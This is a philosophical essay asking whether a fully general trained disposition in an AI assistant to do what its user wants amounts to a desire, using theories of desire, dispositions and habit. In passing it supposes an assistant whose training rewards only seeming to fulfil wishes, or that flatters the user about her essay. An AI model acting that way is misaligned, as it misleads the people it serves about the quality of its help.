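# Is a fully general trained disposition to defer a desire?

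## The question, and the argument that the disposition is a desire

Developers can train an artificial neural network to work out what a person wants and then do it. For example, an assistant might serve one user, Ana, by reading her messages, keeping her calendar and ordering her lunch. Suppose the training works so well that the assistant does what it infers Ana wants in every situation, including unfamiliar ones. Some people would call this a habit and deny that the assistant wants Ana's wishes to come true. Others reply that such a general and adaptable tendency is itself that desire. The disagreement depends on what a desire is, which philosophers of mind were debating long before such systems existed.

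A very large set of adjustable numbers determines the network's policy, which is its mapping from inputs to outputs. In training, the network responds to one of Ana's requests. Ana, or a person or program standing in for her, scores the response, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. After very many rounds, the policy produces the sort of response that scored highly. Nobody writes "fulfil Ana's wishes" into the network. The scores depend only on its outputs, and quite different internal arrangements could produce the same outputs. *Against Coercion* (2026), which applies theories of mind to AI, makes a related distinction between the objective of training and the mechanism a network ends up using to meet it.

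Some AI systems have their goals written down. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town where each character runs on a language model plus a store of text. One character's text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed that goal to the language model, and the character went round inviting the other residents and asking what activities they would like. Ana's assistant has no such text, so the argument that it has a desire has to start from what it would do.

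### Disposition, habit and desire

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits this analysis to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, among others.

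That is nearly right, but it has exceptions that matter for machines. A fragile glass inside packing material would survive a blow, though most people would still call it fragile. Similarly, a spending limit might block an order that the assistant would otherwise place, but the assistant would still be disposed to place it. An object can also respond as if it had a disposition it lacks. A dead electrical wire would conduct when touched if a device made it live whenever a conductor was about to touch it. Likewise, if an outside program caught and corrected the assistant's every lapse, Ana would get what she wants even though the network had no disposition to give it to her. David Lewis dealt with cases like the wire by requiring that an intrinsic property of the object help to cause the response. For Ana's assistant, the object is the trained network, and its deference disposition is its trained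 tendency to do what it infers the people it serves want.

A habit is something narrower, a tendency to respond to a type of situation in a fixed way, whatever the response now leads to. If the assistant ordered soup at noon every day, and kept ordering it while Ana was away in Lisbon for two weeks, that would be a habit. Tsai (2022), in *Habit*, draws on Ryle's work to give a stricter definition, on which an acquired disposition is a habit if and only if its exercise is repeated, automatic and uniform. "Automatic" means that the person does not attend to what she is doing. That is hard to test in a network, so uniformity is the main test for Ana's assistant.

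Ryle also held that drill builds habits, whereas training builds skills by engaging the pupil's own judgment through criticism and example. Engineers say the assistant was "trained", but that doesn't show which of these it went through. Thousands of scored repetitions look like drill, but a policy that works on requests unlike any it was scored on looks more like the product of training in Ryle's sense.

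Nathan Brett, whose objections Tsai sets out and resists, denied that habits must be rigid. He pointed to a dentist who makes a habit of washing his hands with great care, and to a walker whose habitual gait adapts to kerbs and other pedestrians. If Brett is right, some habits are intelligent, and calling the assistant's deference a habit would not count against its also being a desire. The objection that the deference is only a habit would then work only if the habit were a rigid one.

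Desire has no agreed definition, but it does have usual signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. Typically she makes herself a cup, or feels the urge to if she doesn't; she finds the thought of tea pleasant, and her mind keeps returning to it. Theories of desire differ over which of these signs, if any, is essential. Philosophers also distinguish desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, the world ought to match a desire. If Ana's lunch fails to arrive, an assistant that merely believed she had eaten should correct the belief, while one that desires that she eat should do something about the lunch.

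### Two ways of wanting Ana's soup

The sentence "the assistant wants Ana to have what she wants" has two meanings. Suppose that what Ana wants is low-salt soup. The assistant might have a de re desire, a desire for the particular thing that in fact fits the description, in this case the low-salt soup. Or it might have a de dicto desire, a desire for something under a description: that Ana have whatever she wants, whatever that turns out to be. Written out, with x standing for anything Ana might want:

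- De re: for some x, Ana wants x, and the assistant desires that Ana get x.
- De dicto: the assistant desires that, for every x, if Ana wants x then Ana gets x.

Ana's wanting is part of what the assistant desires in the de dicto case, but in the de re case the speaker uses it only to pick out the soup.

The ambiguity is familiar from reports of belief. Quine noticed that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* presents this as a matter of scope: whether "someone" falls inside or outside what Ralph believes. Reports of desire have the same ambiguity. In a textbook example from the linguists Kai von Fintel and Irene Heim, which *On Reporting Attitudes* discusses, Adrian sees a jacket in a shop window and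 wants to buy it, unaware that his companion owns one just like it. The companion can truly report, in the de re sense, that Adrian wants a jacket just like his. Adrian would have the de dicto desire if he wanted some jacket or other that matched his companion's.

The two readings also differ in whether we can swap one description of the soup for another. If the low-salt soup happens to be the cheapest on the menu, then on the de re reading we can also say that the assistant wants Ana to have the cheapest soup, since it is the same soup. We cannot say this on the de dicto reading, because wanting Ana to have whatever she wants is not wanting her to have whatever is cheapest.

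The two desires lead to different behaviour when the assistant's belief about Ana's wish changes. On Monday it correctly believes that she wants low-salt soup and orders some, as either desire would lead it to do. On Tuesday Ana writes that her doctor has lifted the restriction and that she would now like the salty miso. An assistant with the de dicto desire orders the miso, while one with only the de re desire still aims to get her low-salt soup. Had Ana changed her mind without telling anyone, both assistants would have ordered low-salt soup again, and the one with the de dicto desire would have unknowingly failed to bring about what it desired.

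On Monday the assistant with the de dicto desire may also have a derived desire for Ana to have low-salt soup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "realizer desires" as desires for something that would count as an instance of what one already wants for its own sake. Ana's having the soup is an instance of her getting what she wants, so the assistant wants her to have it only as long as it believes she wants it.

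### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument that the assistant has a desire takes five steps.

1. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.
2. A fully general and flexible deference disposition is a disposition to do whatever the system believes will fulfil people's wishes.
3. So a system with that disposition desires that people's wishes be fulfilled.
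4. Since its acts follow its changing beliefs about those wishes, the desire is de dicto.
5. So nothing is left for "mere habit" to mean.

Step 1 is the action-based theory of desire. Its defenders mention belief partly to exclude tics. A woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter, but she does not do whatever she believes would make her stutter. To get from the assistant's disposition to a desire, the argument needs step 1 to imply that whatever is disposed to do what it believes will bring about an outcome desires that outcome. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown defend the converse, that an agent who desires an outcome is disposed to do what she believes will bring it about, and they expressly avoid assuming that desires are dispositions. Someone could therefore accept their principle in full without accepting step 3.

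Step 2 relies on two kinds of generality, breadth and flexibility. Breadth is the range of situations in which a disposition shows itself. For example, the assistant defers to Ana about her taxes as well as her lunch, and does so even when nobody is scoring it. Flexibility is how much the system's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what would bring about a result. If the usual café has closed, the assistant tries another, and if it comes to believe that ordering would leave Ana without the soup she wants, it does not order. Without flexibility, the assistant might only be doing the kinds of things people usually ask for, rather than whatever will fulfil their wishes.

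The step also assumes that the assistant has beliefs. Robert Stalnaker, whose 1984 formulation Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his definition, desires dispose an agent to act in ways that would tend to satisfy them if its beliefs were true, and beliefs dispose it to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if those beliefs were true. Nobody can therefore establish the beliefs first and then look for the desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that one must ask whether an agent's dispositions, taken as a whole, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. So however obliging the assistant is, a critic who denies that it believes anything about Ana will reject step 2.

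Full generality is a supposition of the argument, not a claim about any existing system. Tests could not easily show that a system has it, because it covers situations that will never arise. The literature is cautious about current systems. *Against Coercion* accepts that an AI with internal states functionally identical to human desires would have desires, but treats whether today's models have any as a harder question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these models have the forms of agency that people sometimes attribute to them. A reader can agree with that and still accept the argument, because its conclusion concerns only a system that meets the description in step 2.

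Steps 1 to 3 together imply that a deference disposition with full breadth and flexibility *is* a desire that people's wishes be fulfilled. This identity claim is stronger than saying that the disposition is good evidence of a desire, because it rules out having the disposition without the desire. It does not establish that the desire is intrinsic, meaning that the assistant wants Ana's wishes fulfilled at least partly for their own sake. The assistant might want this only as a means to, say, high scores. Full breadth counts against this, because an assistant that served Ana only for the scores would stop once it believed that nobody was scoring. But full breadth does not exclude some further end that serving Ana always promotes.

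Step 4 applies the soup example. An assistant that switches to the miso, and adjusts its choices in the same way whenever its beliefs about Ana's wishes change, behaves as we would expect if it had the de dicto desire. This one contrast is not enough to determine the exact content of the desire.

People are most likely to feel that something is missing at step 5, and a distinction of Tsai's gives them one more objection. Someone with a habit of playing tennis twice a week may play inventively, because the habit covers only going to the court. Likewise, they could say, the assistant may only have a habit of *starting* to infer and serve whenever a message from Ana arrives, with all its flexibility coming afterwards. But the flexibility in step 2 also covers whether to start. Suppose Ana wants to cook dinner by herself, and the assistant believes that any help would spoil her evening. A system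 with only a starting habit would help anyway, while a system with the disposition in step 2 would leave her alone. When a disposition is this flexible, calling it a habit lets us predict nothing about the assistant's behaviour that calling it a desire would not.

Anyone who calls the disposition "only a habit" must point to something besides the pattern of behaviour, and the main theories of desire differ on whether there is anything else to point to. Action-based theorists accept step 1, so once step 2 is granted, they must accept that the assistant has the desire. Functional-role theorists deny that the disposition in step 1 is enough by itself, because they think a desire is whatever plays enough of a larger role in action, thought, attention and feeling. Reward theorists reject step 1 because they hold that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, so that its representation drives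 a certain kind of learning. Representational theorists also reject step 1, and would grant the desire only if some state inside the network represented the fulfilment of people's wishes and helped to cause the assistant's behaviour.

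## Desire as a disposition to act

So many philosophers accept the action-based theory that Timothy Schroeder, who opposes it, calls it "the standard theory" of desire. Pober (2024) also rejects it in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, but he grants that wanting and acting are closely connected and quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get".

People want plenty of things that they are not trying to get, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. She would get one if it were less trouble, so action-based theorists say that she is disposed to get one, and that this disposition is her desire. With p standing for any state of affairs, such as Janet's having a mango, the simple formula is:

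- To desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that bring p about.

This formula implies that the woman who stutters desires to stutter, since she is disposed to act in a way that brings stuttering about. Most action-based theorists therefore prefer the belief-sensitive formula behind step 1 of the argument, which excludes such tics:

- To desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about.

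Stalnaker's definition in *Inquiry* (1984) ties desire to belief in the same way. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (2021), Pineda-Oliva thinks that "belief" is too specific, because perceptions and memories can also guide an agent to what it wants. He adds that only the guiding states need to be accurate. Janet's craving will still tend to get her a mango if she is wrong about the capital of Australia, but not if she is wrong about where the shop is. A dog could meet this definition, and so could a neural network if something in it guides its behavior in this way.

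### The case for the theory

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) replaced the metaphor of direction of fit with a claim about dispositions. When an agent perceives that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, whereas a desire that p tends to survive and disposes the agent to bring p about.

Smith used this account to argue that motivation always involves desire, a view that philosophers call Humean after David Hume. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Desires are the only states of that kind, so that person also has a desire. Smith developed the view in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and, looking back on the book in 2024, was still convinced that Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

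The best support for the identity claim is Smith's account of desire. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he treats the functional role of a desire as nothing more than a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. If he is right, a system with the whole bundle has the goal.

Some philosophers doubt that the notion of direction of fit is sound, so Pineda-Oliva offers an argument that doesn't rely on it. Desires usually end when we believe that they have been satisfied. An employee who wants to talk to her boss about a raise stops wanting to once she has done it. A rival theory, on which to desire something is for it to appear good, doesn't explain why her desire ends, because the conversation may appear just as good afterwards. The action-based theory does explain it, because we wouldn't expect her to be disposed to bring about what she believes has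 already happened. The assistant likewise stops trying to get Ana her soup when it learns that she is eating it.

Ashwell (2009) argues in *Desires and Dispositions* that a single object can have conflicting dispositions, on grounds that have nothing to do with the mind. If so, the theory can allow for conflicting desires, which may seem to be a problem for it because they would require someone to be disposed both to do something and to refrain from it. Her example is wanting coffee for its taste while also wanting to go without it in order to sleep. Similarly, if Ana wants both an expensive lunch and a smaller food bill, the assistant can be disposed to serve each wish even though it can't act on both.

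### Two meanings of "fully general"

The belief-sensitive formula requires something different of a "fully general" disposition than the simple formula does. An assistant could have a fixed routine for every kind of thing that Ana could want. When it infers that she wants soup, it sends an order to the usual café, and it has similar routines for her taxes, her travel and everything else. It has full breadth, and its routines nearly always work, so by the simple formula it desires that her wishes be fulfilled.

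Now the café closes for good, and the assistant records this. The next time Ana wants soup, it sends the order to the café anyway. It has no flexibility, so by the belief-sensitive formula it lacks the desire. A different assistant might handle only lunches but try any means it thought would work. It would have little breadth but a lot of flexibility, so by the same formula it would have a desire about Ana's lunches.

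So "fully general" can mean "in every situation" or "by whatever means the system believes will work". The two are easy to confuse because "every situation" includes the one in which the café has closed. The assistant with the fixed routines does respond to Ana's wish in that situation, but in a way that it has reason to think is useless. Someone who says that deference is only a habit may be picturing this assistant, while someone who calls it a desire is picturing one that would look for another café.

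### When to ask Ana

The difference is clearest when the assistant is unsure what Ana wants. Suppose it is 0.6 confident that she wants A and 0.4 confident that she wants B. Fulfilling her wish is worth 1 to her, and getting it wrong is worth 0. Asking her first lowers the value to her by 0.1, because she doesn't like interruptions, but she will answer correctly and the assistant will then do what she says.

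If the assistant acts now, it should do A, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If it asks first, the value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. So an assistant that aims to fulfill Ana's wishes will ask first. More generally, if asking lowers the value by c, and q is the assistant's confidence in the most likely wish, it asks whenever 1 − c is greater than q. Here q is 0.6, so it asks whenever c is less than 0.4.

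An assistant with the simple rule "act on the most likely wish" never asks, while one with the simple rule "ask when unsure" asks however inconvenient that is.

| Assistant | Asking costs 0.1 | Asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at fulfilment | Asks (0.9) | Does A (0.6) |
| Does the likeliest wish | Does A (0.6) | Does A (0.6) |
| Asks when unsure | Asks (0.9) | Asks (0.5) |

The assistant that acts on the most likely wish fits the description "does what it infers Ana wants" in every situation. Yet when the penalty for asking is 0.1, it passes up a better way to give her what she wants. This counts against its having the desire to do what she wants only if it believes that asking would help. If it didn't know that people answer questions, its failure to ask would show ignorance rather than indifference.

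The example also shows that the belief-sensitive formula needs a small change. At 0.6, doing A is already "likely" to fulfil Ana's wish, so the formula as worded does not favour asking. An action-based theorist can instead say that an agent with the desire is disposed to choose the act it expects to best serve the desired result.

We can rarely tell what a system is aiming at from one choice. Suppose Ana hates getting the wrong thing, so a mistake is worth −1 to her rather than 0. Doing A is now worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so an assistant aimed at her wishes should ask even if asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. It would then behave just like the assistant that asks when unsure, and we could tell them apart only if asking reduced the value by more than 0.8.

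### Can a patched rule become a desire?

Suppose engineers try to repair the rule "ask when unsure" by adding "unless asking lowers the value by more than 0.4". This works as long as the assistant's confidence is 0.6. If its confidence rises to 0.95 and asking lowers the value by 0.1, the rule still has it ask, for a value of 0.9, although acting at once is worth 0.95. So the engineers rewrite the rule to compare 1 − c with q, where c is the value lost by asking and q is the assistant's confidence.

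Then Ana starts answering in a hurry. If her answers are right three times in four, asking is worth 0.75 minus the 0.1 penalty, or 0.65, which is still more than 0.6. If they are right only two times in three, asking is worth about 0.57, and the assistant should do A without asking. The engineers add her reliability to the rule, then find that it also has to allow for her phone being off and for questions that would give away a surprise.

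A rule that the engineers have patched to match every case they have thought of still differs from the desire. The assistant will go wrong when it meets a case they missed, while a system with the desire would have adjusted to that case without a patch. But if the rule gives the right act for every possible combination of beliefs, the assistant satisfies the belief-sensitive formula. We can't then object that its policy is only a rule, since we could in principle write down the policy of someone who loves Ana as a rule too.

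A critic might still object that the assistant could be working from an enormous list, with a separate entry for each case. The action-based theorist can answer that such a list would be impractical. If the right act depended on just 100 yes-or-no facts, the list would need 2<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A network that handles so many cases must reuse some of the same machinery, so one change of belief alters what it does in many of them.

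This answer makes the list unlikely, but it leaves open what would be true of a system that had one. Stalnaker's definitions, followed strictly, seem to imply that such a system has both beliefs and desires. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that desire depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

### The nervous tennis player

Some critics of the theory argue that a person can have a desire without any disposition to act on it. Federico Lauria imagines a Romeo whose depression has destroyed his dispositions to act but who still wants Juliet to fare well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. One could reply more simply that Romeo would help her if he were able to, but Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against defining a disposition's triggering conditions so broadly, because every desire would then automatically come with a disposition. The argument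 about Ana's assistant doesn't depend on whether Romeo's case is possible, because it needs the disposition to be enough for the desire, and the case would show only that some desires exist without a disposition to act.

Dennis Stampe's 1986 example is more threatening. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will make him double fault, but he doesn't want to double fault.

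Something similar could happen to Ana's assistant. Suppose its notes warn that any mention of Friday's party will spoil Ana's surprise, and that having the word "party" in its notes makes the assistant more likely to use the word in its messages. Its belief that mentioning the party would spoil the surprise then helps cause it to mention the party, though it has no desire to spoil anything. Some of its apparent deference might work the same way. It might note that Ana would like to hear that her essay is good, and then tell her so just because those words are in its notes.

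One answer is that the tennis player's disposition is too narrow. He is disposed to serve badly in one way, but not to do *whatever* he believes would produce a double fault. If he believed a heavier racket would produce one, he would not borrow it. We could change the story so that he would, and so that he would also look up and practise other ways of serving badly. But then nerves would no longer seem a good explanation, and we might suspect that he wants to lose. Likewise, words that leak from the assistant's notes can't explain why it stays silent when Ana wants silence.

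Another answer comes from the metaphysics of dispositions, where Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work may undermine some of the assumptions behind objections to the dispositional view. The player resembles the dead wire that a device makes live at the moment of contact, because his belief makes him nervous and his nerves give him a tendency he did not have before. If he had wanted to double-fault, that desire would have existed before he formed a belief about how to do it.

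Ruth Millikan and David Papineau revise the theory so that desires are states whose *function* is to produce action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire may have this function even when it fails to dispose anyone to act. Causing a double fault is not the function of the player's belief, so the belief is not a desire for one.

This version handles Stampe's case well, but it makes desire depend on more than present dispositions, since what a state is for presumably depends on its history. The assistant's training made high-scoring responses more probable, which might give its deference the function of fulfilling wishes, or equally of *seeming* to fulfil them, if that is what raised the scores. A network that had the same weights by chance would have the same disposition with no function at all. Someone who accepts this version can still say that the assistant has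 the desire, but not that the disposition alone is sufficient for it.

### Radioman

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't do this to hear music or the news, or for any other purpose. Quinn doubted that this state would make his choices rational. Later writers call the character Radioman, and many conclude that he has no desire to turn on radios, despite his disposition to do so.

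Suppose Ana's assistant is like Radioman. It defers whenever it encounters a wish, but it takes no pleasure in deferring and sees nothing good in Ana's getting what she wants. If Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, it is hard to see why this assistant should have a desire that Ana's wishes be fulfilled.

Pineda-Oliva replies that Radioman does have the desire. He thinks the case is puzzling because Radioman acts for no further purpose, but people do this too. Someone might follow a bird's flight just for the sake of it, and we explain this by saying she wanted to. In some versions of the story, Radioman protests that he detests turning on radios. Pineda-Oliva compares him to a drug addict who says she detests the drug while taking it. She desires the drug, and she also desires not to desire it.

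The comparison with the birdwatcher may show that Radioman has *a* desire, but it is not the kind that the identity claim requires. The birdwatcher wants to perform the action itself. An assistant like her would want to defer, which is different from wanting Ana's wishes to be fulfilled. If Ana's sister turned up with the soup, an assistant that wanted to defer would have missed a chance to do so, while an assistant that wanted Ana's wishes fulfilled would have got what it wanted without doing anything.

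Pineda-Oliva's second reply fits the assistant better. He changes the story so that the victim is disposed to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, this man turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic, or starts to sing. Pineda-Oliva expects us to readily say that he wants noise. Like Quinn's character, he need not be pursuing any further end, but he will now bring about one result, noise, in many different ways. A fully flexible assistant resembles him much more than it resembles Radioman.

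Pineda-Oliva too takes habits to be rigid, and by that account the original Radioman may not have a desire. Pineda-Oliva gets up and paces whenever he answers the phone, whereas his desire to visit Canada could lead to many different actions in many circumstances. Radioman has a single response to a single stimulus, which seems more like the pacing. If he would also plug in an unplugged radio or buy batteries for it, he starts to look like the man who seeks noise. If he wouldn't, an action-based theorist can agree that he has no desire and attribute his behaviour to habit. Neither case refutes the theory, although Pineda-Oliva didn't need to insist that the original Radioman has a desire.

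The phrase "whenever it meets a wish" raises a further difficulty. Pineda-Oliva holds that loving chocolate is a tendency to form desires to eat chocolate, rather than a desire itself. Each of those desires ends when the person has eaten some. He contrasts this with wanting a long and healthy life, which is a single desire that takes a lifetime to satisfy. Perhaps the assistant's deference is like loving chocolate, just a tendency to form desires, first for Ana to have soup and later for her to have a taxi.

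The assistant's behaviour between requests would help to decide which of these it resembles. If it does nothing until the next wish appears, it is like the chocolate lover who has just eaten. If it checks which cafés will be open tomorrow, or finds out about Ana's allergies, it is already acting for the sake of wishes she does not yet have. An assistant disposed to do whatever it believes will fulfil her wishes, including her future ones, should behave in the second way.

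None of this gives the assistant any sense that deferring is in any way good. Pineda-Oliva suggests that a demon might be unable to give Radioman such a complex disposition without also making him think that turning on radios is good in some vague sense. That may be true of people, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of a network trained only by rewarding its outputs. The action-based theorist does better to deny that desire requires such a thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rats want to get away from cats, and they do not seem to represent anything as good.

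Other theorists take Radioman's indifference more seriously. Pober reports that Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder consider it a strength of their reward theory that the theory does not attribute the desire to him, and functional-role theorists can say that he lacks too much of what usually goes with wanting.

### Desires that only redescribe an action

If Thomas Nagel is right in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the assistant could have a desire, but a much less interesting one. Suppose someone does something now because it will probably make her happier later. We can then say that she desires her future happiness. But according to Nagel, we can say this simply because the thought of her future happiness moved her. It doesn't follow that a desire helped cause her action.

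Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, shows how influential this passage has been. Philippa Foot applied it to a man who goes shopping today so that he will not be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid hunger, she allowed, but here "wants" indicates only the direction of his motivation. Jonathan Dancy went further and applied the point to all desires. Pigden reconstructs Nagel's argument from two statements, which for the assistant would be:

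1. The assistant orders soup because it believes that this is likely to fulfil Ana's wish.
2. The assistant desires that Ana's wish be fulfilled.

The second statement follows from the first. Nagel is said to infer that it adds nothing to the first, so that the desire is only what Pigden calls a "logical or conceptual shadow" of the belief and the action. If so, the identity claim is true but uninformative. People who ask whether the assistant *really* wants Ana to have what she wants already know that its beliefs about her wishes move it to act, and are asking whether anything further explains why they do.

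Pigden thinks the argument fails. He says it defeats at most one rather silly argument for the Humean view, and only if our ordinary concept of desire is not a causal one, which he denies. Whether the concept is causal matters because one statement can follow from another and still report a cause. If Ana has sunburn, for example, it follows that the sun burned her, and the sun was still a cause of the burn.

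The action-based theorist can add that a disposition is more than a record of what someone has done. Unlike Nagel's shadow, which appears only when somebody acts, the assistant's disposition is present overnight, when no thought about Ana is moving the assistant. We can also infer from it what the assistant would do tomorrow if Ana asked for miso.

The same belief also moves some agents and not others. In Pigden's example, the belief that there is ice cream in the fridge gives him a reason to act but gives none to someone who doesn't want ice cream. Nagel hoped to show that some beliefs, such as the belief that another person is in pain, would move anyone who was fully rational. Even if he was right, a belief about Ana's taste in soup seems unlikely to be one of them. We could train one network to infer her wishes and fulfil them, and another to infer them just as well and sell the information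 to advertisers. Both would believe that she wants soup, so something other than that belief must explain why only one of them orders it. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version of the Humean view, on which action always requires a desire and the only other mental state it requires is a belief about means and ends. On this view, we can explain why the network orders the soup without appealing to pleasure or a judgment of value.

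Carolyn Morillo objected that desires are supposed to explain actions non-trivially, so they must be separate from actions. Saying that the assistant ordered soup because it was disposed to order soup would explain very little, but its disposition to do whatever will fulfil Ana's wishes also explains why it asked her a question on Tuesday and left her alone on Friday. Pober mentions that David Armstrong identified dispositions with their causal bases. On that view, the assistant's desire would be whatever state of the network causes this whole pattern of behaviour.

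Even a disposition with real causes behind it might not be a desire in the sense that people care about. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that a judgment that something is good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire. If the assistant serves Ana because it judges that it ought to, it will do whatever it believes will fulfil her wishes, just as it would if it wanted them fulfilled. The belief-sensitive formula does not distinguish the two cases.

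Action-based theorists can respond that no mere belief in goodness could move anyone to act, or they can add something to the theory, such as a disposition to feel pleasure. Adding pleasure would give up the identity claim, because the disposition to act would no longer be enough. Smith responded to a similar worry, about hopes and wishes, by speaking more broadly of "pro-attitudes", Donald Davidson's term for the various ways of being in favour of something. The MIT notes warn that this can make the Humean view trivial, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire. The broader term also raises a more specific problem for Ana's assistant, because it would let us say that the assistant is in favour of her getting what she wants, but not whether it wants this for her or only thinks it a duty.

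## Desire as a larger pattern of action, thought and feeling

If a judgment of duty can move an agent just as a desire does, the two may differ in what else comes with the desire. Someone who wants Ana to enjoy her lunch will usually do more than order it. She will be pleased if the soup arrives hot, notice a new allergy warning on the menu, and wonder afterwards whether Ana liked it. Functional-role theorists think a desire is whatever plays enough of this larger role in action, thought and feeling. The assistant's disposition to defer already plays part of that role, because it leads the assistant to act, and these theorists would ask how much of the rest it plays.

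### A state, an interpretation or a profile

David Lewis thought that ordinary talk about the mind works like a theory made up of platitudes. For example, we all know that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, and that getting it usually pleases them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how his method turns the platitudes into a definition. We join them into one long sentence, replace each mental word with a variable, and look for the states that make the sentence true. In a toy version, x stands in for wanting Ana to have soup, y for believing that an order will get it to her, and z for pleasure:

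- There are states x, y and z such that x and y together tend to cause an order for soup, and x tends to cause z when word comes that Ana has eaten it.

Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. It contains no mental words, so we could check it against a brain or a network without first deciding what counts as a desire. If it is true, whatever state takes the place of x is the desire. The real sentence would be far longer, and Lewis did not require a state to fit it perfectly.

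Lewis's account demands more than the action-based theory because it requires a state that plays the role. In the enormous list with a separate entry for every case, one entry makes the system order soup and another makes it look for a new café, but nothing tends to cause both. Lewis could therefore deny that this system wants anything, even if it always gives Ana what she wants. A network that reuses the same machinery in many cases is a better candidate for having a desire.

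Other functionalists define the role of desire using the scientific psychology of human beings instead of platitudes. By that definition, a network might not count as having a desire, however well it served Ana, because it works so differently from a brain. Critics call this version chauvinistic for that reason.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view that an agent has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour as a whole makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. They did not look for an inner state behind the behaviour. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

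Dennett required that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system *better* than treating it as a physical object or a piece of engineering. By this test, a thermometer has no beliefs or desires, even though we could predict it by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to tell us. The test also lets us tell habits from desires. If an assistant has a fixed routine for everything, a list of its routines predicts all its behaviour, including the useless order to the closed café, which we would not expect if it wanted Ana to eat. No manageable list would predict what the fully flexible assistant does. We do much better by supposing that it wants Ana's wishes fulfilled, so an interpretationist should say that it does.

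A skilled puppeteer could also make a marionette behave like a rational agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rule out the marionette with a condition they call the Reality Requirement. According to Sorbonne Université's lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, the condition is that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. Ana's assistant is closer to the marionette than most machines are because it defers to her. When she writes that she wants it to order the miso, her desire about what it should do is a large part of why it does it. An assistant that only followed explicit instructions might fail the requirement, but the fully general one passes because it also does things that nobody has any views about, such as trying a second café while Ana is asleep on a plane.

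Dennett later thought a good interpretation was not enough. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that builds on his later work, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. The adjustable numbers in a network do not seem to care about anything, so by this standard the assistant probably has no desires.

Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief lies between these views and the theories that require consciousness. He treats a belief as a profile of dispositions to behave, to think and to have conscious experiences, and he counts a being with only part of the profile as a borderline believer. If we extend the account to desire, an assistant that behaves and reasons as if it wanted Ana's wishes fulfilled, but feels nothing, is a borderline case. Whether it really wants this would have no definite answer, just as there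 is none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that experience belongs in the profile. They know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that a profile with experience explains more than one limited to behaviour and thought.

### What training alone could supply

The training that produced Ana's assistant scored only its outputs. Such training will reliably produce a feature of desire only if the feature improves the outputs or comes along with something that does. It is therefore easier to explain how the training would produce the actions typical of desire than how it would produce the other usual features.

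Pleasure has the weakest connection with training. On the simplest pleasure-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take pleasure in it seeming so and displeasure in it seeming not so. Galen Strawson supported a theory of this kind by imagining creatures that could feel but had no disposition to act, and that would still seem to want whatever would please them. Training could easily teach the assistant to write that it is delighted Ana liked the soup, because people tend to give friendly messages high scores. But the message would earn the same score whether or not the assistant felt any delight.

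Whether the assistant could feel pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think it is a distinctive feeling, or a dimension of experience like the loudness of sounds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to expect either in current language agents. Other philosophers think an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it, which would explain how a hot bath and a difficult crossword can both be pleasant although they feel so different. If so, pleasure can't help us decide whether the assistant has desires, since we would need to know about its desires before we could say that anything pleased it.

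Schroeder proposes, more mechanically, that pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. Training might produce something similar. An assistant handling several errands at once would do better if it kept a running estimate of how well things were going for Ana, and the estimate would rise when her soup arrived. On Schroeder's proposal, though, that rise counts as pleasure only if the assistant wants things to go well for her.

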